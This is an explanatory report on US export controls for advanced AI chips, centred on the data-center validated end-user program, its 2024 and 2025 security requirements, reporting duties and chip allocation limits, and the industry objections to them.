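# Security requirements in US data-center validated end-user authorizations

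## How the United States licenses AI chip exports, and what a validated end user is

The US government grants validated end-user (VEU) status to foreign companies in advance, so that suppliers can ship them listed goods without seeking a license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the status in 2007. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on commercial and dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses). In October 2024 it added a version of VEU status for data centers that use controlled AI chips, and in January 2025 it added detailed security requirements to that version.

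Many of those requirements concerned the data center more than the chips. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as they stood in August 2026, an operator needed a credible plan to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and respect human rights, or a track record of doing so. An operator can fall short on all of this while its chips stay in their approved racks. The central question is therefore whether a government that approves a foreign data center to receive AI chips may regulate only where the chips go, or also how the operator runs the data center. This question is partly legal, because US export law mainly governs the movement of goods, software and technology, and partly practical, because an official can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

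### How an export license works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that determine which goods, software and technology need a license, and for which destinations and users. Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarizes the act as authorizing the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country. The EAR also cover some products made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. This matters for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the chips that the US company Nvidia designs.

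An exporter first finds the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code on BIS's Commerce Control List. It then checks whether that code requires a license for the destination, and whether anything about the buyer or the intended use creates a separate license requirement. If a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export under certain conditions without individual approval. If none is available, it applies to BIS for a license.

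An application to export AI chips covers one particular sale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in August 2026, the applicant had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total computing power of the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would generally license no more than the quantity on the order. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for the product and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant has to overcome a default answer of no, while case-by-case review has no such default. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips, subject to conditions.

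The EAR sort destinations into country groups, and AI chip rules refer most often to Country Group D:5. It contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Macau is not in the group, so the rules usually say "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

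Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply AI chips to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that entity is located. Guidance issued on May 31, 2026 reaffirmed this requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). For example, a supplier needs a license to sell controlled chips to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the chips never enter China.

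### The controlled chips and servers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's defense modernization as the reason, particularly its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the Chinese state uses civilian technology for its armed forces. The controls covered certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and goods for use in Chinese supercomputers.

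The chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the servers, assemblies and components that contain them under 4A090. (The 3 stands for electronics and the 4 for computers.) The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. For a given chip,

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of 2 appears because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

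A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original technical test with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Paragraph .a covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough processing performance into each square millimeter of silicon. Without this density test, a buyer could have assembled many small chips into an equally powerful system. Paragraph .b covered a band of chips somewhat below these levels.

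Some servers are classified elsewhere on the control list because of another feature, such as encryption, and their AI chips could have been overlooked. The 2023 rule therefore added a ".z" paragraph to nine other ECCNs to mark products that also meet the AI chip thresholds. A server classified as 5A992.z, for instance, is listed under encryption but treated as an AI product for licensing.

### Why the 2023 rules created demand for a faster route

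The 2022 controls were about China. The October 2023 package kept them and was meant to close loopholes in them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It did so partly by extending the license requirement to many more destinations, covering Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 apart from a few close partners. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, and D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both in D:4. Neither is under a US arms embargo. The concern was mainly that chips sold to them would be passed on to other countries, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* attributes the restrictions on their chip purchases to this risk.

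The Gulf states were also where companies wanted to build very large data centers. The law firm King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* describes the result as a heavier regulatory burden on businesses building with US technology in many countries. A large data center usually buys its chips in stages, so a developer could face a series of applications, any of which BIS might delay or refuse after construction had started. Lenders and customers dislike this uncertainty. A developer would benefit if BIS vetted the site once and then let the shipments go ahead, and BIS already had a program like this for other goods.

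### The validated end-user program of 2007

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the validated end-user program in July 2006, in a draft rule on trade with China, and received 57 public comments totaling more than 1,000 pages. In slides presenting the final rule, BIS (2007) said it aimed to make commercial exports for civilian use easier and to deny China technology that would help modernize its military.

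The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), which took effect on June 19 of that year, eased export controls by creating the validated end-user authorization. It also added restrictions, including a new control on military end uses and a requirement for statements from China's Ministry of Commerce for most licensed exports worth more than $50,000. The authorization's first destination was China, which the later data-center program excluded. By the time of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the authorization covered China and India.

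When a company submitted to a US government review and passed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added its name to a list in the EAR, together with the goods it could receive. BIS's *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* added approved Chinese end users to that list in October 2007. Once a company was listed, any exporter with an order from it could ship the listed goods at once, according to BIS's archived web page *Validated End-User Program*. BIS presented certainty as a benefit alongside speed, since the buyer no longer had to wonder whether a license would be granted.

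Under the 2012 text, approval excluded goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons, allowed only civil end uses, and let suppliers ship only goods for the validated end user's own use. So even the original program regulated some of what happened after delivery, by restricting what the company did with the goods. It seems to have contained little resembling a general standard for running the facility.

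These terms fit a factory well but a data center badly. A company that owns a machine tool normally uses it itself, while much of the data-center industry's business is renting computing power to other companies. A rule that the goods be for the buyer's own use does little to determine which tenants are acceptable.

### Diversion, remote access and the theft of model weights

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that its authorization does not allow. For example, a company might buy AI servers for a data center in Singapore and then ship them to China without a license. In November 2026, House Democrats were seeking records on a diversion investigation connected with Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

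Remote access is the use of chips over a network, usually by renting cloud computing, without possessing them. For example, a Chinese AI company can train a model on rented chips in another country's data center while the chips stay where the export license requires. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes this practice as the target of BIS's latest rule.

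Theft of model weights is a separate problem because it doesn't require moving or renting a chip. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. An intruder could, for example, break into a server in the Gulf and copy the weights of an American company's model.

Diversion, remote access and the theft of model weights require different safeguards. An inspector who counts chips on site can discover diversion but learns nothing about the tenants. To control remote access, the operator has to know its customers and sometimes what they are computing. Preventing weight theft requires network security, locked rooms and trustworthy staff. A government that regulates only where the chips go can address diversion but has weak protection against the other two risks.

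For most of this period, US law also did less to control risks other than diversion, such as remote access. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. However, BIS's November 2026 rule made assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote customers that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable.

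VEU status gave BIS a way to address this gap. Because the status is voluntary, BIS can attach conditions to it that it has not imposed on exporters in general, and an operator that finds them too onerous can keep using ordinary licenses. This makes the conditions easier to justify legally, at least when they have some connection to the chips. How far BIS should have gone beyond preventing diversion is a separate question that depends on the individual requirements.

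### Four dates

- October 2, 2024: BIS extended VEU status to data centers through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which promised a rigorous government review of each candidate.
- January 15, 2025: BIS published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI diffusion rule. As the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* recounts, it divided the data-center authorization into a Universal and a National VEU, and it added a control on exports of model weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and JD Supra (2025) reports that three paragraphs of baseline security obligations were to take effect only on January 15, 2026.
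- May 13, 2025: Two days before the general compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The text nonetheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, and was still there when the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) took stock of it.
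- December 2026: The diffusion rule is formally gone, for the most part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, rescinded it and introduced a license requirement for chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster counts most of the January 2025 provisions as removed, with a few surviving. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the data-center VEU framework among the deletions. BIS is taking public comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

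## The October 2024 program: application, review and reporting

The October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) renamed the 2007 program "General VEU" and set up a "Data Center VEU" beside it, with different eligible countries, a longer questionnaire and more frequent reports. BIS asked each applicant to describe its security and planned to write any specific obligations into that company's approval letter. The rule itself contained no security standard that every data center had to meet.

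*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the BIS press release that announced the rule, describes the program as a way to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centers that house advanced AI systems, and to spare exporters a series of individual licenses. So BIS meant from the start to influence how operators ran their data centers. Its power to do so depended on which parts of the program bound operators and which only gave officials information.

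### Eligible applicants, places and goods

A data center's operator could apply, as could an exporter or reexporter that wanted to supply it. The US government could also nominate a candidate, which could decline. Every applicant filed an advisory opinion request, which companies use to ask BIS how the EAR apply to a planned transaction.

As of November 2024, the codified text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* covered any destination that required a license for AI chips, except those in Country Group D:5. A data center in Saudi Arabia could therefore qualify, while one in Japan generally didn't need the status because suppliers could usually ship chips there without a license. BIS did not exclude Macau until January 2025.

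Besides chips, approval could cover any other item on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for the destination and was "necessary for a data center". This would include some networking and encryption equipment. BIS excluded "600 series" (military) items and anything it controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

An approved Saudi operator could install the goods it received only at its own facility. It could move them within Saudi Arabia only to another of its approved locations, and it needed separate permission from BIS to send them abroad. General VEUs could also use their goods at a facility they effectively controlled but did not own. BIS did not include this option for data centers, and a strict reading of the rule would have caused difficulty for companies that install their chips in rented space. The January 2025 text addressed cases where the ch

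owner and the operator were different companies more directly, by requiring each to hold an authorization.

For data centers, BIS also dropped the General program's requirements that buyers use the items themselves and, in China, use them only for civil purposes. The data-center paragraph barred the activities described in part 744 of the EAR, which covers restricted buyers and sensitive end uses such as nuclear and missile work. Otherwise, operators could rent out computing power, and BIS relied on disclosure to learn who the customers were.

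### The questionnaire

BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* lists the questions as of late 2024. Part A applied to all VEU candidates and covered basic facts such as ownership, addresses and the goods wanted. Part B added ten headings for data centers. The table combines both parts and shows whether the regulation also set a fixed rule on each subject.

| Subject | What the applicant had to disclose | Fixed rule in October 2024 |
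|---|---|---|
| Customers | Current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similar exceptional circumstance prevented it | No limit on whom to serve, beyond part 744; customer reports twice a year |
| Site security | Physical and logical security at each location, for example round-the-clock monitoring | None |
| Staff access | Policies on employees' access to the building and its systems | None |
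| Information security plan | Cybersecurity; logging and monitoring; computing power needed for each use; cloud configuration and tenants' access; personnel security; incident response | None |
| Network | Infrastructure, architecture and service providers | None |
| Supply chain | A risk management plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors | None outside the plan |
| Outside ties | Relationships with any government or military organization, and with parties on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List | None on ties as such |
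| Export compliance | Training program and compliance procedures | Records, reports and on-site reviews |
| Goods | Each controlled item, its specifications and the reason for needing it | Approved items only, at the operator's own facility |

("Logical" security means controls on access through software and networks. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters need a license to send specified goods, and the Military End-User List does something similar for companies that BIS has identified as military end users.)

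The preamble, BIS's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register, differed slightly from this questionnaire. Only the preamble included compliance with relevant National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards in the cybersecurity plan and covered ties to parties on several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists. The questionnaire was stricter on suppliers, covering all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors, while the preamble mentioned only "prohibited" technology and vendors. A careful applicant would probably have answered the broader version each time, since BIS could ask for additional information anyway.

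### From disclosure to obligation

Most of the table's right-hand column is empty because the security questions called for descriptions, which officials would then judge case by case. An operator with weak locks or no insider-threat program did not automatically fail. The supply-chain question, which called for a plan to keep Chinese equipment out of the data center, came closest to a fixed standard. An operator already using Chinese network switches would have had trouble describing such a plan truthfully.

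A company's answers could still have some effect later, because BIS treated the contents of an application as continuing representations. The company had to report any material change promptly, both while the application was pending and after approval. A company that told BIS about a permanent guard force and then dismissed the guards would presumably have had to report this, and BIS could have reconsidered its approval. This made it harder for an operator to let its security decline without BIS knowing, but it did not require good security in the first place.

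The approval letter was where BIS could impose real security obligations. It would list the permitted goods along with any conditions, which BIS said it would tailor to the national security and foreign policy risks of the case. BIS gave these examples of commitments that it might require:

- to put physical and logical security requirements in place;
- to deny access to people working for entities or countries of concern;
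- to deny access to any national working for a party on the Entity List;
- to allow inspections by US officials;
- not to supply computing power above "prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern.

The last of these would have directly limited remote access, years before BIS wrote a general rule on the subject. BIS did not say what the thresholds were or promise to use any of the five conditions in a given letter. Under the October 2024 program, BIS thus had wide power over how a data center was run but told applicants little about how it would use that power.

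One reasonable argument for this approach is that a site in a country with close US ties and few Chinese tenants may not need the same conditions as one with many. Another is that officials can demand more from riskier applicants. But developers would have had to settle the design of a building before learning what BIS wanted in it. Outsiders would also have had difficulty judging the program, because the public list of VEUs has columns for names, goods and locations but none for security conditions. BIS moved far from this approach in January 2025, when it published common guidelines. For Universal VEUs, it ruled out any further requirements as a condition of the original approval.

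An operator was no longer bound by the conditions attached to an item once that item stopped requiring a license for the data center's location or became eligible for a license exception there. BIS could therefore have ended an operator's security commitments for older chips by relaxing the export controls on those chips, even if the data center still housed valuable model weights.

### The End-User Review Committee

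The interagency End-User Review Committee decided each application. BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures* lists the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy as members, with Commerce as chair and other agencies joining where appropriate. The procedures date from the 2007 program, and BIS did not rewrite them for data centers.

The committee needed a unanimous vote to approve a candidate or add goods to an existing approval, but only a majority to remove a VEU or goods from its approval. An agency that disagreed with a decision could take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a higher interagency body, so one department's objection was not necessarily final.

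The committee had 30 calendar days to decide. That period began only once all the agencies had the complete application, and it paused whenever the committee was waiting for more information. Because the questionnaire was so long, applicants could easily have waited several times as long.

BIS gave the committee an unranked, non-exhaustive list of factors to consider. They included the applicant's record of appropriate use, its compliance with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its technology plans, and its agreement to on-site reviews. The committee could also consider whether officials needed to visit the site before approval. Another factor was the applicant's ability to guard against "the misuse and diversion of computing resources". Because this factor included misuse, the committee could weigh the risk of remote access as well as smuggling.

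The committee also considered factors outside the applicant's control, such as the destination country's own export controls and its support for multilateral regimes, through which governments coordinate such controls. According to the preamble in the Federal Register, officials would also consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, and an interested company's national government would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments to make them. In its press release, BIS said only that the program "may include" such assurances, and the regulation did not mention them. The difference may not have mattered much in practice. The State Department had a vote and approval had to be unanimous, so a company whose government refused to cooperate would have had poor prospects anyway.

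BIS added provisions on assurances to the regulation in January 2025, but they are not quite consistent. In the text still in place in May 2026, section 748.15 allows the US government to seek assurances before it approves a National VEU, the single-country authorization. The accompanying guidelines, however, make applicants for a National VEU eligible only if a government-to-government arrangement exists, and they allow revocation if either government withdraws from it.

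A refusal created no new license requirement, and the company could still apply for ordinary licenses, although four departments would by then have seen its customer list. The October 2024 text made approval subject to revision, suspension or revocation, entirely or in part, and did not specify grounds. The January 2025 guidelines were more explicit about the consequences of breaking the terms, which could include loss of status in one country or worldwide, denial of chip allocations or export licenses, and other penalties under US law.

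### Reports, records and on-site reviews

Before the first shipment, the supplier had to obtain a signed certification from the data center on how it would use the goods and its compliance with the program. The supplier also had to notify the data center in writing of what it was shipping under the authorization, either for each shipment or for several together, and both sides kept these notices. Reexporters, who ship from outside the United States, reported to BIS twice a year on the quantity, value and destination of their deliveries, compared with once a year under the General program.

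The data center itself had to report to BIS by July 15 and January 15. Its reports had to include, "as appropriate", an inventory of the goods received, the dates of receipt and the recipients, a description of how it was using its computing power, and a list of current customers and what each was doing. BIS would review the related records periodically and could ask to review them on site. In the certification, the operator agreed to let US officials visit to verify that it was complying with the conditions of its approval. These visits depended on consent because BIS has no general power to enter buildings abroad. The obvious sanction for refusing a visit was loss of VEU status.

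In January 2025 BIS changed what the data center had to report:

| Duty | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inventory of goods received | Inventory, plus an account by facility covering parent and subsidiary companies |
| Deliveries | Dates and recipients | Dates |
| Use of computing power | Description | No regular report |
| Customers | List, with each customer's use | List from National VEUs only, without use |
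| Records | General EAR recordkeeping rules | Five-year retention, with BIS audits of records and facilities |
| Compliance | Prompt report of material changes | The same, plus continuous monitoring and notice of any unmet requirement |

BIS kept the existing reporting requirements. The new chip account was due about two weeks after those reports, on February 1 and August 1. It covered chips the company had bought, transferred and installed, and those lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. This would have made missing chips much easier to notice.

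BIS would have learned less about how the chips were used from regular reports under the January 2025 terms than under the October 2024 terms. Under the October terms, an official might have read that a particular customer was training a large model and asked why. Under the January terms, a Universal VEU did not have to report its customers at all, and a National VEU did not have to describe its customers' work. BIS partly made up for this by limiting certain uses and requiring usage logs, which it could inspect. But it would have needed a reason to inspect them, and the regular reports would have provided fewer reasons.

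The questionnaire changed along similar lines. BIS now required customer lists only from applicants for National VEU status. It also narrowed the data-center question about government and military ties to Macau and D:5 countries. This probably saved applicants little work, because Part A still covered such ties to any country. BIS also asked applicants for National VEU status how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, and suggested measuring response times between the chips and nearby secure servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be less than about 300 kilometers away.

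### The record of approvals

No data center appears to have been publicly approved. Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR lists every validated end user, as BIS explained in a 2025 rule on the program. When BIS created Data Center VEU status, the list had eleven entries, all General VEUs in China or India. BIS's version of May 17, 2026 had five, all still General VEUs. BIS had removed six entries, including the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel.

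The public list is good but imperfect evidence. BIS said in its 2024 press release that an approved data center could begin receiving goods once it was listed in the EAR by name and location. But the January 2025 text allowed a company to show suppliers its approval letter before the list was updated, so an approval could have gone unpublished for a time. An approval could also have come in the period of about six months between the May 2026 version and the November 2026 rule, which, by Gayed's account, deleted the data-center framework. That seems unlikely, because the government had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

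BIS estimated in the Federal Register that it would receive ten applications. For paperwork purposes, it counted them in a category averaging 29.4 minutes per submission, which cannot have been realistic for an application that had to explain a data center's network and security plans. The list contains only approvals, so it does not show how many companies applied or how many the committee rejected.

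Timing probably explains much of the result. BIS invited applications on September 30, 2024, and said that more regulation and guidance on the program would follow. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced the application terms fifteen weeks later, and the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind that rule before companies had to comply with it. A company with a large building to finance had good reason to wait for stable terms, which never came. Meanwhile, the government had prepared for the shipments. *New BIS License Types* (2025), a notice to exporters, added separate codes for Universal and National VEU deliveries to the electronic export filing system.

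When BIS did give foreign AI companies advance approval by name, it used a different list. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempted two UAE-based AI companies from the license requirement for AI chips, effective July 10, 2026. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) identifies them as Core42 and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, and BIS has 30 days to decide, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

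## The January 2025 framework: two authorizations and their chip limits

The diffusion framework made data-center VEU status much more valuable, because it limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy without that status. Under the October 2024 program, an operator that disliked BIS's conditions could use ordinary licenses instead, and in countries such as Malaysia its suppliers usually needed no license. In January 2025 BIS required a license for the most advanced chips everywhere, capped how many it would license to most countries, and let companies with VEU status exceed the cap. BIS wrote that the caps would encourage companies to meet the conditions for the status.

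VEU status was still voluntary, but the rule left companies from outside the closest US allies with no other realistic way to fill a very large data center with American chips. Companies planning one therefore had to accept the security requirements. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set both export and security terms for the world's most powerful AI systems.

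### Three groups of countries

BIS gave the lightest treatment to the United States and 18 listed partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It said their governments had taken measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company both located and headquartered in these places could receive chips under a new license exception after signing a certification. The buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from unlisted countries, so the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) slightly overstated the policy when it described it as "no restrictions".

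The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was. A company headquartered in Poland could not use it even for a data center in Germany, because Poland was not on the list.

BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau. All remaining countries fell into a middle group, and the chip limits applied mostly to them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, lists India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in this group, and notes that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states were missing from the top group. CSIS suspects that, to join the top group, an ally also needed to pass an unofficial test of whether its export controls and enforcement resembled those of the United States.

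### What a company could buy without the status

BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly 15,800 for an H100. Dividing each limit by that figure gives a number of H100 chips:

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100 chips | Who shared the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 per calendar year | 1,700 | One buyer |
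| Ordinary licenses (country allocation) | 790,000,000 for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | All buyers without VEU status |
| Ordinary licenses, with government assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 for 2025–2027 | 100,000 | All buyers without VEU status |
| National VEU, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | One company in one country |
| National VEU, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | One company in one country |
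| National VEU, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | One company in one country |

The small-order exception was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Shipments under it needed no license and did not count against the country allocation. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and notify BIS in advance of any shipment above about 200 H100s. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not buy 1,700 chips through each of its subsidiaries. A smuggler could presumably still have set up several companies with no visible connection.

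Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation and would then deny further applications. The allocation was cumulative over three years. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward it, and chips stopped counting once they failed or were resold. Every country in the middle group received the same allocation, so India's was 50,000 chips, the same as Luxembourg's. A government could obtain up to twice as much by giving the United States assurances about protecting the technology.

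Suppose a Malaysian company wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Without VEU status, it could have bought 1,700 under the exception and applied for licenses for the rest. Even with Malaysia's entire allocation, it would have been about 48,000 chips short. With National VEU status, it could have bought all 100,000, and another 220,000 by 2027.

The rule was less clear about an American company that built in Malaysia without VEU status. One paragraph of the regulation gave companies headquartered in listed countries a presumption of approval with no quantity limit, while the next applied the country allocation to any shipment into an unlisted country. The preamble supports the reading with no limit, because it describes the allocation as a limit on end users headquartered outside the listed countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial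 Intelligence Diffusion* says that licensed chips for any company without VEU status would count against the host country's allocation. This uncertainty alone would have given an American company reason to seek the status.

### How Universal and National status differed

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | Headquartered in the United States or a listed partner | Headquartered anywhere except Country Group D:5 and Macau |
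| Reach | Data centers worldwide, except in Country Group D:5 and Macau | One country per authorization |
| Expansion | Notice to BIS 180 days before shipments to a new data center | A separate authorization for each new country |
| Quantity | Shares of the company's own computing power | A fixed ceiling for each company in each country |

Universal status suited companies such as Microsoft and Google, which operate data centers in dozens of countries. But a holder had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorization, and BIS could require a license for the move or add conditions for entering a new country.

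National status was meant mainly for companies from the middle group. The ceiling started at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025, rose by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, and then by 50,000 a quarter until it reached 320,000 at the start of 2027. BIS said it had set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of cluster (a group of chips that work together on one task) it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The preamble does not show the calculation behind the limits, so outsiders could not easily check them.

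BIS set no overall limit on National VEUs in a country. Five companies with the status could together have installed 1.6 million H100s in the United Arab Emirates by 2027, without using any of the country's allocation of 50,000. This suggests that BIS was more worried about who controlled computing power, and how much any one company could gather, than about how much a country had. It also explains why the security requirements mattered so much to the design. BIS would allow a company that had agreed to them more than six times as many chips as all the country's unvetted buyers combined.

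### The location limits for one million chips

A Universal VEU had no fixed ceiling, but it had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and the listed countries. In its guidelines, the Bureau of Industry and Security measures each limit against the company's total AI computing power, which is the combined TPP of all chips at or above the 3A090.a threshold that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own anywhere in the world. Chips rented from an unrelated owner do not count toward the total.

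For a US company that owns one million H100s, the total is about 15.8 billion TPP, and the limits work out as follows:

- At most 50 percent could be outside the United States, which is 500,000 chips. This limit applied only to US-headquartered companies, and BIS would measure it on the two dates each year when chip accounts were due.
- At most 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 listed partners, which is 250,000 chips. These also counted toward the 500,000.
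- At most 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group, which is 70,000 chips.

The company could, for example, have kept 500,000 chips at home, put 250,000 in Ireland and Japan, and spread the other 250,000 over the middle group. The 7 percent limit would have required it to use at least four middle-group countries. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia alone, it would have had to own about 1.43 million worldwide.

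The Bureau of Industry and Security's January press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes the percentages as shares of a company's chips, which is accurate only if all the chips are equally powerful. By CSIS's conversion, Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100. If half of the million chips were B200s, the company could have placed either about 115,000 H100s or about 50,000 B200s in Malaysia. A company that sent its newest chips abroad and kept its older ones at home would therefore have reached the limits sooner than a count of its chips suggests.

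The percentage limits sometimes allowed fewer chips than the National ceiling. Our company with one million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia as a Universal VEU, while a National VEU could have had 100,000 there by the end of 2025. The eligibility rules seem to have allowed an American company to choose National status instead, which would have made sense if it wanted to focus on one foreign country. By 2027, a company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide for its 7 percent share to match the National ceiling of 320,000.

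### When companies had to comply

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, four months before the general compliance date of May 15. Shipments already on their way on May 15 could proceed under the old rules if they arrived by June 16. BIS made the new exceptions and authorizations available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

Companies could wait until January 15, 2026 to meet three paragraphs of security requirements, which covered baseline data-center security, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and personnel vetting. Applicants had to certify in advance that they would meet these requirements by that date.

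The delay was partly reasonable, because a company cannot rebuild a data center or obtain a security certification in a few weeks. But it also allowed companies to install chips before the protections were in place. A National VEU approved in mid-2025 could have installed 100,000 H100s by December without yet having to meet the main security standards. BIS could have tied the early quarterly increases to progress on security, but the published schedule depended only on the date.

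### The dispute over the limits

Chipmakers objected mostly that the limits would help their foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, told BIS that export controls are an important security tool. But it argued that a complex and burdensome system would make alternatives to American AI technology more attractive, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Nvidia, Oracle and other companies asked the Trump administration to reconsider the policy before May 15, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA & Other Tech Giants Demand Trump Administration To Reconsider "AI Diffusion" Policy*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

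The strength of this argument depends on the time frame. CSIS judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. But data center operators in the middle group also had to think about the 2030s, and the limits gave them a reason to avoid depending on one supplier country. CSIS thought some middle-group countries might jointly develop their own, more modest set of AI technologies, independent of both the United States and China.

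The association also doubted that BIS had the resources to run the system. Export Compliance Daily notes that the administration had recently decided to cut the agency's budget by 10.5 percent. BIS expected the rule to produce only 800 additional submissions. Even if that estimate was right, staff would have had to track chip totals for most of the world's countries and audit security at data centers far from Washington. This seems to me one of the more serious objections, since an unenforced security requirement mainly burdens honest companies.

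Oracle was the most outspoken of the cloud companies. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive vice president, called the planned rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad" a week before BIS released it. Oracle had more at stake than most. CSIS reports that the company planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit there. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also criticized the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily.

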